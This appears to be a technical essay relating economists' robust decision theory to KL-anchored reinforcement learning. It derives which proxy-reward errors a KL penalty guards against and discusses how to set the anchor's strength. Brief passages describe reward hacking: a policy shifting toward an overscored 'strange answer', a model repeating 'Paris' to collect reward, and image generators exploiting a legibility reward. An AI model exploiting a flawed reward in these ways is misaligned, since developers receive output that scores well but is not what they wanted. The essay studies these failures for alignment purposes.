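In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Sims objected to treating the worst case as a standard for good decisions. Economists were then starting to apply these methods to monetary policy. A person who reapplies the criterion to each new set of choices can violate the sure-thing principle, and can even accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Sims preferred to use the worst-case calculation as a quick way to generate beliefs to consider. He thought the decision maker should discard those beliefs if they obviously make no sense.

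The charge of violating the sure-thing principle applies to constraint preferences, but Strzalecki's theorem shows that multiplier preferences satisfy the principle for bets with unknown odds. Hansen and Sargent largely agree with Sims that the worst case needs to be inspected. They take their test of whether it is believable from the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010), they also recommend using the probability of mistaking one model for another to keep the amount of robustness plausible.

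Sims's second complaint is harder to answer. The monetary studies examined small errors in a model's coefficients while making firm assumptions about larger matters. They used approximations that hold near normal conditions and ignored the floor under interest rates. In such a model the bank can always cut rates further, so a robust rule may depend on cuts that would be impossible in a deflation. Sims feared that the language of robustness would distract from problems like this.

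The studies also assumed that output above its normal level is just as harmful as output below it. This assumption is about utility, but the economists' adversary changes only probabilities, so a bank with the wrong loss function cannot correct it by lowering θ.

### A robust rule that a small error can defeat

Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, showed that unstructured alternatives can miss errors that matter in practice. They used Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson's model of the American economy, with one equation for inflation and one for the gap between actual and potential output. They let the errors in both equations take any form, subject to a limit on their total size, and calculated the best interest-rate rule as that limit became very large. The rule raises the interest rate by 3.10 points for each percentage point of inflation and by 1.41 points for each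 point of the output gap.

They then asked how the rule would perform if the model had left out an extra quarter's lag in the effects of output and the real interest rate. They re-estimated the model with the missing lags and varied its coefficients within the range of statistical error. The "extremely robust" rule made the economy unstable for some coefficients inside a 20% confidence region. A version of the Taylor rule, which moves the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation and 0.5 for each point of output, kept the economy stable everywhere inside a 60% region.

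This is because an error in the estimated effect of interest rates does more damage when the bank moves them further. In the unstable case, the immediate effect of the real interest rate on output is −0.51, while the estimate is −0.32. After a lasting one-point rise in inflation, the robust rule raises the real rate by 2.1 points and the Taylor rule raises it by 0.5. Because of the 0.19 error, output at first falls by 0.40 points more than estimated under the robust rule and by 0.10 points more under the Taylor rule. The unstructured description omits this link between how far the bank moves rates and the size of the resulting error in output.

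Onatski and Williams chose the timing and the loss function to make the contrast sharp, and they warn against treating the example as support for any one description of uncertainty. They recommend estimating where a model's errors come from. In their estimates, much of the aggressiveness of robust rules came from doubts about very slow movements in the economy, which the model was not built to describe. The robust rules became less aggressive when they considered only fluctuations lasting 6 to 32 quarters.

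The structured layer partly remedies this. Hansen and Sargent show how to build a set of structured models whose coefficients are uncertain and may vary over time. An economist can use such a set to include doubts about the effect of interest rates explicitly, but still has to know to worry about that coefficient.

### The price of dynamic consistency

Epstein and Schneider proposed making constraint preferences consistent over time by enlarging the set of models until it is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every model that can be built by combining one-period forecasts from the models in it. If one model gives a recession a 2.5% chance and another makes an extreme forecast of what would follow a recession, the enlarged set must include a model that makes both forecasts.

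Hansen and Sargent calculate how much the adversary gains by first making a future unlikely and then distorting it. Suppose the budget is 0.05 nats over two periods and the reference model gives a 2.5% chance of a recession in the first period. If the adversary leaves that chance alone, it can use at most 0.05/0.025 = 2 nats to distort what happens after a recession. If it first lowers the chance to one in 10,000, which uses about half the budget, it can use about 0.025/0.0001 = 250 nats. This amount grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The same is true of every event whose reference probability is below 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9%.

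Making the set rectangular combines these unlimited distortions with the ordinary 2.5% chance of a recession. Hansen and Sargent prove that, in continuous time, the enlarged set contains every model that is absolutely continuous over finite intervals, so the original budget no longer restricts anything. The resulting decisions are implausibly cautious, and the worst case will usually fail Good's test.

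Epstein and Schneider can reply that they never meant the enlarged set as a list of the models a person considers possible, since they distinguish those models from the set that represents the person's preferences. But with that distinction, someone who wants to check whether a worst case is believable loses the main advantage of having a set. Hansen and Sargent instead make only the structured set rectangular, by limiting its members at each moment, and control the unstructured models with a penalty. The resulting preferences are consistent over time, and one can still check whether the structured worst case is believable.

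### Events that nobody has conceived of

Every set described so far contains probability distributions over a list of states that somebody drew up. Formenti compares the fear of misspecification with Savage's distinction between the "small world" a person has articulated and the "grand world" they have not. Relative entropy applies only within the small world. An event that nobody has conceived of is not on the list, so it has no probability, not even zero.

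In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", a rule for extending beliefs when the list of possible states grows. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out some states and divides their probability among the rest in proportion to the probabilities they already had. In reverse Bayesianism, the person adds new states and scales down the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, so the relative likelihoods of the old states stay the same. Suppose a bank gives growth a 60% chance, stagnation 30% and recession 10%, and then realises that a pandemic could shut down the economy. If it gives a shutdown a 5% chance, the other three fall to 57%, 28.5% and 9.5%.

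The bank might instead discover a new action, such as buying bonds. Each old state then splits into several, one for each effect the purchases could have, and the total probabilities of the old states keep their ratios. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms that keep a person's choices consistent as they become aware of more possibilities. The rule does not determine how much probability the new states should receive, so the 5% has to be chosen some other way.

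A KL ball around the bank's old beliefs excludes any beliefs that give the shutdown a positive chance, because the old beliefs gave it none. With Q for the old beliefs and P for the new ones, KL(P||Q) is infinite even if the new chance is only one in a million. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(Q||P), is finite. Of all the beliefs that give a shutdown a 5% chance, the ones that reverse Bayesianism recommends minimize KL(Q||P), at −log 0.95 = 0.051 nats. But the economists' adversary is penalized by KL(P||Q). Once the bank gives the shutdown a 5% chance, the adversary can raise that chance to 20% for a penalty of 0.14 nats, and the ball offers protection against having underestimated it.

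A bank could try to prepare by adding a state called "none of the above", as Karni and Vierø do in later work on people who know that their awareness is limited. To use this state in a robust decision, the bank would have to assign it both a probability and a utility. In the example at the start of this section, with θ = 2 and a probability of one in a billion, a utility of −40 for the extra state gives the action a value of −2.17, while −100 gives −58.6. The decision would then depend mostly on the bank's guess about how bad an event it could not describe would be.

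## Working out which errors a KL anchor hedges

An AI developer with a faulty reward is like a central bank with the wrong loss function. The economists' adversary cannot correct that error. A KL anchor protects against some reward errors, but we can't reliably tell which ones from its resemblance to the economists' formula.

### The policy that the anchor produces

For a single prompt, the anchored objective is Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π||π0), where r(y) is the proxy reward for response y. The policy that maximises it tilts the reference exponentially towards high reward:

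π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective shows that any policy π has the value

β log Z − β KL(π||π*)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, and its value is

F(β) = β log E₀[exp(r/β)]

where E₀ is an average over the reference policy's own responses.

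Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time, a detailed answer 9.9% of the time and a strange answer 0.1% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5. At β = 1, Z is 0.900 + 0.269 + 0.148 = 1.318, and the anchored policy gives the three answers 68.3%, 20.4% and 11.3% of the time. Its expected proxy reward is 0.77 and its divergence from the reference is 0.49 nats, so its value is 0.28. A policy that always gave the strange answer would have a reward of 5, but its divergence would be 6.9 nats, so its value would be −1.9. The anchor prevents that extreme, but the strange answer still rises from 0.1% of responses to 11.3%.

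The odds between two responses under π* are their odds under the reference multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain how a bad score can affect the policy despite the anchor. If the reference gives two outputs the same probability, the proxy alone determines which becomes more common, so the policy reproduces any error in the proxy's ranking. The paper shows that standard training of image generators with a reward for legible text can produce noisy pictures with blurry backgrounds. The reference can also cause problems, because when two outputs have equal scores, one that the reference rarely produces stays rare, however good it is.

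### The same algebra with the roles reversed

The economists' value was V(θ) = −θ log E[exp(−u/θ)]. Substituting r for u and −β for θ gives F(β). Ortega and Lee (2014) point out in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that a single formula of this kind runs from the minimum through the mean to the maximum as its parameter changes sign. For a lottery over the three answers with the reference's probabilities, the minimum is 0, the robust value V(1) is 0.07, the mean is 0.10, F(1) is 0.28 and the maximum is 5.

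When applied to beliefs, the formula with the reversed sign describes someone who exaggerates the chance of good outcomes. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, identifies it with a theory of wishful thinking by the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, in which a person distorts their beliefs to feel better about a choice, subject to a penalty measured by relative entropy. An anchored policy's probabilities determine which responses it gives, so they are not distorted beliefs of this kind. But its formula is not pessimistic either, since it moves the policy towards whatever the proxy scores highly, including responses that score highly by mistake.

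| | Economists' robust decision | KL-anchored policy |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | The probabilities of outcomes | The reward |
| What the reference describes | The world | The AI system's behaviour |
| Who is limited by relative entropy | An imagined adversary | The policy itself |
| Direction of the tilt | Towards low utility | Towards high proxy reward |
| Effect of a lower coefficient | Lower θ: a freer adversary and more protection | Lower β: a freer policy and less protection |
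| Meaning of zero probability | The adversary cannot use the event, so the decision ignores it | The policy cannot take the action, so no reward can tempt it |

The last row bears on the objection that an anchor protects only inside the reference's support. A bank is exposed to events that its model rules out, but an anchored policy never gives a response that its reference rules out. However, the policy can still give any response that the reference can give. At β = 1, scoring 10 points below another response cuts a response's odds relative to that one by a factor of 22,000, but no finite score brings its probability to zero.

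*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) combines both uses of relative entropy in one model. One term limits how far an agent's actions can move from a prior policy, and another limits how far its beliefs about the environment can move towards the worst case. In the solution, the agent first replaces each action's expected reward with its robust value V(θ), then tilts the prior policy towards actions with high robust values.

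The gamble from the economists' example, which pays 0 with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01, shows how much the second term adds. Suppose a reference policy chooses equally often between this gamble and a sure loss of 0.5. With an anchor of β = 1 and no allowance for error in the probabilities, the policy takes the gamble 60% of the time, because the gamble's expected loss is only 0.10. If the agent also allows for error in the probabilities, with θ = 2, the gamble's value falls to −1.81 and the policy takes it 21% of the time. The anchor is the same in both cases, and alone it does not protect against the risk that the 1% is too low.

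### The reward errors inside the guarantee

A second way of writing the anchored objective does contain an adversary, one that attacks the reward and leaves the probabilities alone. Let Δr(y) be the error in the score of response y, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. A positive error is an overstatement. For every policy π,

min over Δr with E₀[exp(Δr/β)] ≤ 1: Σ π(y) [r(y) − Δr(y)] = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π||π0)

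The left side is the policy's expected true reward under the worst error in a certain set, and the right side is the objective developers already use. Maximising that objective therefore also maximises the worst-case reward.

The proof needs only Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Take the average under π of Δr/β − log(π/π0). This equals the average of log[π0 exp(Δr/β)/π], which is at most log E₀[exp(Δr/β)], which the constraint keeps at or below zero. So the average overstatement under π is at most β KL(π||π0). The error

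Δr(y) = β log[π(y)/π0(y)]

reaches that limit exactly. It also satisfies the constraint, because E₀[π/π0] is the sum of π's probabilities, which is 1.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this set and the worst error, and extends both to sequential decisions. The paper's β is the inverse of the coefficient used here, so its constraint has exp(βΔr) and its worst error is (1/β) log(π/π0). A large β in the paper therefore means a weak anchor, whereas a large coefficient here means a strong one.

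No larger set of errors would keep the bound true for every policy. For any error Δr outside the set, tilting the reference by exp(Δr/β) towards the responses that the error overstates produces a policy whose true reward is below the bound.

Ortega and Lee first made the argument, for a single decision. Their adversary subtracts an amount from each action's reward and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. The worst-case amount includes an extra constant, but it is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choice. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the argument to sequences of decisions and to many penalties on the policy besides relative entropy. They proved that the best policy with such a penalty is also a best policy for the worst-case reward without it.

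Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied a bonus for random behaviour, which involves no reference policy. Without π0 in the constraint, the errors must satisfy Σ exp(Δr/β) ≤ 1. With three responses and no errors, the sum is 3, so the set of allowed errors excludes the case in which the reward is right. Eysenbach and Levine therefore concluded that the method is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this conclusion to the missing reference policy. With π0 included, the sum for an error-free reward is exactly 1. A stronger penalty then enlarges the set, whereas Eysenbach and Levine had suggested that it might reduce robustness.

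Eysenbach and Levine also proved a bound for changes in the environment, which is nearer to the economists' concern. The bound requires the developer to train on a pessimistic version of the reward, based on its logarithm. They illustrate the idea with a simulated robot that pushes a puck to a goal. With ordinary training, the robot settles on one route and almost always hits a barrier that the experimenters add later. With the bonus for randomness, it learns many routes, some of which still work. An anchor to a reference that always took the same route would not encourage this variety.

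### What an average over the reference's responses permits

Every error in the set must satisfy E₀[Δr] ≤ 0. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since exp(E₀[Δr]/β) is at most E₀[exp(Δr/β)], which the constraint keeps at or below 1. This means the proxy cannot overstate reward on average over the reference model's own outputs, so it can overstate the reward of some responses only if it understates the reward of others.

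A uniform overstatement fails this test but doesn't harm the policy, because adding the same constant to every score leaves π* unchanged. It only makes the guaranteed level too high by that constant. Harm to the policy comes from errors that differ between responses.

The worst errors for the three answers, at β = 1, are:

| Answer | Reference probability | Anchored probability | Proxy reward | Worst error | True reward under the worst error |
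|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.900 | 0.683 | 0 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Detailed | 0.099 | 0.204 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Strange | 0.001 | 0.113 | 5 | 4.72 | 0.28 |

The anchor hedges against an overstatement of about 4.7 on the strange answer, provided that the proxy understates the plain answer by 0.28. Each answer starts with a share equal to its reference probability, and the shares can total at most 1. Overstating the strange answer by 4.72 multiplies its share by 113, from 0.001 to 0.113, so the other two shares must shrink from 0.999 to 0.887 in total. Because a share grows exponentially with the overstatement, an overstatement above log 1,000 = 6.9 would take the strange answer's share past 1, however much the proxy understates the other two answers. For the plain answer, the maximum overstatement is only 0.1.

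If the reference never gives a response, that response's share stays at zero however large the proxy's error on it. The bound still holds for any policy at a finite divergence from the reference, because such a policy never gives that response either.

The last column has the same value in every row. Ortega and Lee proved that this always happens at the optimum, where the adversary makes the agent indifferent among its choices. A developer can inspect this worst case, as economists inspect their worst-case model. For the anchored policy, it is a world in which the differences between scores mean nothing and every answer is equally good. That may be a believable worry for a reward model that fits noisy human judgements, but a developer who fears that the highest-scoring answers are disastrous is worried about a different error.

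Brekelmans and colleagues show the same trade-off in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. With a stronger penalty, the agent tolerates larger reductions, but its guaranteed value is lower.

### What the guarantee promises

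For errors inside the set, the anchored policy's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus β times its divergence. In the example, this lower bound is 0.77 − 0.49 = 0.28.

Now suppose the proxy is right about the plain and detailed answers, but the strange one is truly worth −100. The proxy overstates its reward by 105, and E₀[exp(Δr)] is about 4 × 10⁴², far above the limit of 1. The policy's expected true reward is 0.204 × 1 − 0.113 × 100, or about −11. The reference's is about zero because it very rarely gives the strange answer. The policy has moved only 0.49 nats and still loses 11 points, because the penalty depends on how rare the strange answer was, not on how bad it is.

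The same use of Jensen's inequality shows that for any error, including those outside the set, the policy's expected true reward is at least F(β) − β log E₀[exp(Δr/β)]. In the disastrous case this bound is −98, which is correct but too low to be useful. For milder errors, the formula shows how much the guarantee weakens. The economists' bound similarly falls as the distance between the model and the truth grows.

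The guarantee also doesn't limit how far the policy can fall below the reference. Suppose the proxy is right about the detailed and strange answers, but the plain answer is truly worth 10 instead of 0. This error is well inside the set because the proxy never overstates anything. The anchored policy's true reward is 7.6, well above the guaranteed 0.28. But the reference earns 9.1, so training has made the system worse by 1.5 points without violating the guarantee. A developer deciding whether to deploy the trained policy or keep the reference needs to compare the two directly.

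Checking in advance that the errors lie inside the set is difficult because the condition depends on rare responses. A developer who grades 1,000 responses from the reference has a 37% chance of seeing no strange answer, and would then find no error. Grading the trained policy's responses is more informative, because a sample of 20 has a 91% chance of including a strange answer. For that policy, the bound holds exactly when the average overstatement over its own responses is at most β KL(π||π0), or 0.49 in the example. If the other two scores are right, the bound still holds with an overstatement of up to 4.4 on the strange answer, even though any overstatement there puts the error outside the set for which the bound is guaranteed for every policy.

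The KL penalty on a response does not depend on how reliable its score is. It penalizes a rare but correct proof as much as a string of nonsense that is equally rare under the reference model. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) observes that multiplier preferences likewise treat all forms of misspecification symmetrically. He and colleagues argue that only outputs with spurious scores need the penalty, which would require a developer to tell them apart or to make the reward itself robust.

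### The penalty as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain the penalty without an adversary. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. The anchored optimum π* has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence. In the example, the prior odds of the strange answer against the plain one are 1 to 900. The evidence favours the strange answer by a factor of 148, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 6. Training that minimises KL(π||π*) is then variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior.

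Their account emphasizes, more than the adversarial one does, that without a penalty the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum post based on the paper, gives an example in which a model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Many different sentences would have earned the full reward, and repeating the word earned nothing extra, but the model came to mention Paris as often as possible. A prior over ordinary text keeps the outputs fluent and varied, which was also part of the reason for the penalty in the early OpenAI experiments.

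The reading is most convincing when the reward is a yes-or-no condition. If developers want a model that never swears, they can set the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and keep the rest in their original proportions. The result is the reference policy conditional on not swearing. Sampling from the reference policy and redrawing whenever a text contains a swear word gives the same distribution.

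But inference does not correct errors in the evidence, which here is the reward model's scores. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one. They take the reward model as given, and acknowledge among the limitations that it is a proxy which language models can exploit. If the strange answer is truly worth −100, its score is wrong, and 0.113 is the correct posterior probability given that wrong score. A better training algorithm would only bring the policy closer to that probability. Raising β reduces the influence of all the scores, accurate and inaccurate alike.

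In the comments on the forum post, one reader called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and preferred to write diversity into the reward if people want it. Another replied that people may never be able to give good feedback on complex tasks, such as telling the truth, and that staying close to existing data protects against optimising bad feedback. That reply justifies the penalty by robustness, a justification that the Bayesian formula alone does not provide.

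Commenters also asked about models that act in an environment, for example by querying a search engine. The two readings can then give different answers. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a fair gamble that pays 10 or −10, and its reference policy picks each half the time. At β = 1, the KL-anchored policy depends on the expected rewards, 1 and 0, and takes the gamble 27% of the time. Bayes' rule applied to whole histories, including the outcome of the gamble, gives 99.98% of the probability to histories with the gamble, nearly all of them wins. This calculation changes the odds of the gamble as well as the agent's choice, which is Hashidate's wishful thinking again. The two calculations agree for a single text response with a fixed score, because no chance outcome follows the choice.

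Researchers have found further problems with treating reinforcement learning as inference. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu argue that an agent must account for how its actions affect what it will later observe and learn, and that the popular version of the framework neglects this. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) adds that the usual approximation to the probability that an action is optimal can be arbitrarily poor.

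The set of reward errors is more useful than the posterior to a developer deciding whether to trust an anchor, because it identifies mistakes the anchor would not protect against. The posterior better describes what the trained model will sound like. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian perspective offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

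## Setting the strength of the anchor

The economists' bound and the guarantee against reward errors both depend on a chosen coefficient. Economists choose θ by checking whether the available data could have distinguished the worst-case model from their own. A developer can use the same calculation to compare a policy with its reference model, but the result measures how detectable the change in policy is and doesn't show how wrong the reward might be.

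### Could the data have exposed the error?

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, base the choice on a statistical test. A statistician has T periods of data and knows that either the reference model or the worst-case model produced them, with equal odds. The statistician picks the model under which the data are likelier. The detection error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one:

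error = ½ E[min(L, 1)]

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the worst-case model divided by their likelihood under the reference model, and the average is over data from the reference model. The error is 50% if the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become easier to tell apart.

To set θ, an economist tries a value and solves the robust problem to obtain the worst-case model. The economist then simulates many data sets from both the reference model and the worst-case model, each as long as the real data set, and counts how often the test picks the wrong model. If the test is very rarely wrong, the economist could probably have ruled out the worst-case model from the real data already, so the economist raises θ and starts again.

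When the adversary shifts the average of normal shocks by w standard deviations each period, the simulations are unnecessary. The error is Φ(−|w|√T/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The divergence over the whole record is K = w²T/2 nats, so the error is also Φ(−√(K/2)). Anderson and colleagues calculate it for 200 quarters:

| Shift per quarter (standard deviations) | Divergence over the record (nats) | Detection error | Chernoff bound |
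|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 44% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 24% | 39% |
| 0.14 | 2.0 | 16% | 31% |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 8% | 18% |
| 0.40 | 16 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Economists have not agreed on a threshold for the detection error probability. According to the online QuantEcon lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini regarded models with probabilities above 20% as plausible. Another QuantEcon lecture, *Doubts or Variability?*, uses 10%. For shifts of this kind, these thresholds correspond to 1.4 and 3.3 nats over the whole record.

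The last column comes from an idea of the statistician Herman Chernoff. Since min(L, 1) is never more than Lᵃ for any a between 0 and 1, the error is at most ½E[Lᵃ]. With a constant shift, the bound falls fastest at a = ½, by a factor of exp(−w²/8) each period. The rate w²/8, called the Chernoff entropy, is a quarter of the relative entropy per period.

Dividing log 2 by the Chernoff entropy gives a half-life, roughly the amount of extra data needed to halve the chance of mistaking one model for the other. Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, use half-lives to check worst-case models of American consumption growth. They adjust θ until the worst case is a chosen distance from the nearest structured model, and the corresponding half-lives are 142 to 668 quarters. Half-lives for the distance between the worst case and their baseline model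 are shorter, but even the shortest is 60 quarters, or 15 years.

### Why the same θ can mean different amounts of doubt

*Doubts or Variability?* (Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, 2009) compares a model of consumption in which every shock is permanent with one in which shocks fade. In QuantEcon's version of the second model, 98% of each shock survives to the next quarter. Permanent shocks do more lasting harm, so at the same θ the adversary distorts them about five times as much. With 235 quarters of data, a θ that gives a detection error of 10% in the first model gives about 40% in the second. When Barillas and colleagues hold the detection error fixed instead of θ, the two models imply almost the same asset prices.

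This also separates two interpretations of θ that are both consistent with the formula for V(θ). Anderson and colleagues point out that if 1/θ measures a person's dislike of risk, it should stay the same when the environment changes, but if it measures fear that the model is wrong, it should change with how easily the data could distinguish the worst-case model from the reference model.

### The lowest usable θ

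When losses have no limit, a low enough θ leaves the robust problem without a solution. Suppose utility is −x²/2 and x has a standard normal distribution under the reference model. If the adversary raises the variance of x to R, expected utility falls to −R/2 and the penalty is θ × ½(R − 1 − log R). For θ above 1, the adversary's best choice is R = θ/(θ − 1), which is 2 at θ = 2 and 11 at θ = 1.1. At θ = 1 or below, the harm always grows faster than the penalty, so the adversary raises the variance without limit and the value is minus infinity. If every action has this value, the decision maker cannot rank them. With bounded utility, the value stays finite, and V(θ) approaches the utility of the worst possible outcome as θ falls.

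QuantEcon calculates the breakdown point for a consumer who doubts a model of future income. It equals the variance of the shocks to consumption divided by the square of one minus the discount factor, or about 9.1 in the lecture's example. At θ = 15, the detection error is 33% with 40 quarters of data, 15% with 80 and 2% with 160. With 40 quarters, the error is still about 20% at the breakdown point, so every θ for which the consumer's problem has a solution passes the 20% test. With 160 quarters, even some values of θ well above the breakdown point fail the test.

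### A concern that follows the evidence

A fixed θ does not respond to news about how well the models are doing. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets it respond. An agent has several structured models, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and judges each action by its average multiplier value across them. After t observations, the agent sets

1/θ = LLR / (c × t)

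The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better the best model in a much wider class fits the data than the best structured model does. The constant c is the agent's tolerance for a poor fit. If one of the structured models is right, the average LLR goes to zero and the agent comes to trust that model. If all of them are wrong, 1/θ settles at a positive level.

One of Lanzani's examples shows why an agent needs some concern of this kind. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and wins or loses 1 on each bet. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent's two models put the chance of heads at 90% and 40%. The 40% model fits the data better, so an agent who trusts it keeps betting on tails and loses 0.2 per round on average. Under Lanzani's rule, the average LLR approaches 0.081, the divergence of the truth from the better model. The agent prefers staying out to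 betting on tails once 1/θ exceeds log 1.5, or 0.405, so it stops betting if c is below 0.2.

Lanzani asks that the agent do about as well in the long run as its best guaranteed payoff, even if every model is wrong, and nearly as well as possible if a model is right. When a single structured model fits best whatever the agent does, some value of c achieves both goals, under a mild continuity condition. Rules that make the concern grow faster or slower relative to the average LLR fail in some decision problems. But Lanzani does not guarantee that one value of c works in every problem, so the right value may depend on what is at stake.

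The rule can also produce cycles. In Lanzani's model of a central bank, the bank's models explain the effects of a cautious policy well, so the bank becomes less concerned about misspecification and tries a more aggressive policy. Its models explain the effects of that policy badly, so it becomes more concerned and returns to a cautious one.

### Fixed β, a moving β or a cap

A developer can fix β and accept whatever divergence results. Another option is to set a target for the divergence, raising β when the policy is too far from the reference and lowering it when the policy is too close, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. A third is to put a hard cap on the divergence. If training finds the best policy in each case, all three methods produce an exponential tilt of the reference policy, but they respond differently to the proxy reward.

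The reference policy from the earlier example gives a plain answer 90% of the time, a detailed one 9.9% and a strange one 0.1%. These answers score 0, 1 and 5, respectively.

| β | Divergence from the reference (nats) | Share of strange answers | Error in telling the policies apart from one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 1.1% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 11% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 49% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 93% | 3.5% |

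Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. So a developer who leaves β at 1 when switching to a reward model with a wider range of scores could raise the share of strange answers from 11% to 93%. A target or cap of 0.49 nats would keep the share at 11%.

The cap has the opposite weakness, because unlike the fixed penalty it ignores the size of the scores. If all the scores were a hundred times smaller, a policy with β = 1 would hardly move, but a policy that used its full cap of 0.49 nats would still give the strange answer 11% of the time. This matters if the size of the scores means something. In the usual reward model fitted to human comparisons, the gap between two scores is the log odds that a judge prefers one response to the other, so a tiny gap means that judges barely favor either one.

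Unlike Lanzani's rule, none of the three responds to evidence that the reward is wrong. A moving β depends only on how far the policy has moved. A developer following Lanzani would have people grade fresh responses from the policy during training, and strengthen the anchor when the reward model predicted their judgements badly.

### Why the economists' thresholds do not carry over

The error formula also applies to a single response, with the trained policy π in place of the worst-case model and π0 as the reference. The error is then half the sum, over all possible responses, of the smaller of the probabilities that π and π0 assign to each response. It is at least exp(−KL)/4, where KL is the KL divergence of π from π0.

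To prove this, take the smaller of π and π0 for each outcome, and let S be the sum of these. The larger ones sum to 2 − S, which is at most 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ√(π π0))² is at most 2S. By Jensen's inequality, Σ√(π π0) is at least exp(−KL/2). So S is at least exp(−KL)/2, and the error, which is half of S, is at least exp(−KL)/4.

Policies with a small divergence are therefore always hard to tell apart, but policies with a large divergence can be too. For example, a particular text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 10% under the reference policy, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a trained policy produces that text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference, the divergence is 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻¹⁰⁰) + 0.99 × log 0.99 = 2.25 nats. Yet someone who sees one response and guesses which policy produced it will, at best, be wrong 49.5% of the time. For the economists'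 small, steady shifts, the same divergence corresponds to an error of 14%.

A more basic difference is that a developer knows which policy produced a response but doubts the reward. The equivalent of the economists' test is therefore whether the human judgements could have exposed an error in the reward. Suppose the strange answer is equally likely to be worth its score of 5 or −100, and people grade 1,000 responses from the reference policy. If at least one response is strange, the developer learns which value is right. In the 37% of cases where none is, the developer has to guess and is wrong half the time. The detection error is therefore about 18%, close to the economists' 20% threshold, so a cautious developer would take the possibility of −100 seriously.

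A stronger anchor would limit the damage from this error, but if the error were real, no finite β would make training better than keeping the reference policy. The true reward is about −11 at β = 1, −1.0 at β = 2 and −0.15 at β = 5, compared with −0.001 for the reference policy. Grading 3,000 responses instead would cut the detection error to 2.5%.

### Best-of-n as a measuring stick

A developer can also improve responses without training, by generating n of them and keeping the one with the highest score. This best-of-n method gives a concrete sense of how much selection a nat represents. If no two responses have the same score, the kept response's rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has density nuⁿ⁻¹ instead of 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the divergence:

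log n − (n − 1)/n

Ties make the divergence smaller, so this is the maximum. It is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Ziegler and colleagues allowed divergences of 6 and 10 nats for descriptive and cheerful writing, which would take about 1,100 and 60,000 responses to reach.

Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference, a limit that a KL budget doesn't impose. With n = 16, the policy in the example gives the detailed answer 80% of the time and the strange one 1.6% of the time, at a divergence of 1.4 nats. The anchored policy at β = 1 has a divergence of 0.49 nats but gives the strange answer 11% of the time. Best-of-16 also has the higher proxy reward, 0.88 against 0.77. If the strange answer is worth −100, the true reward is −0.8 for best-of-16 and about −11 for the anchored policy. A lower KL divergence is therefore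 not always safer, because you can't tell from the divergence which responses became more likely.

### Per token or per response

Training reports may give the divergence per token or per response. The divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts the trained policy writes. A policy that diverges from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token diverges by 2 nats over a 200-token answer and by 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. A cap of 10 nats per response allows an average of 0.05 nats per token for the answer and 0.001 for the chain of reasoning.

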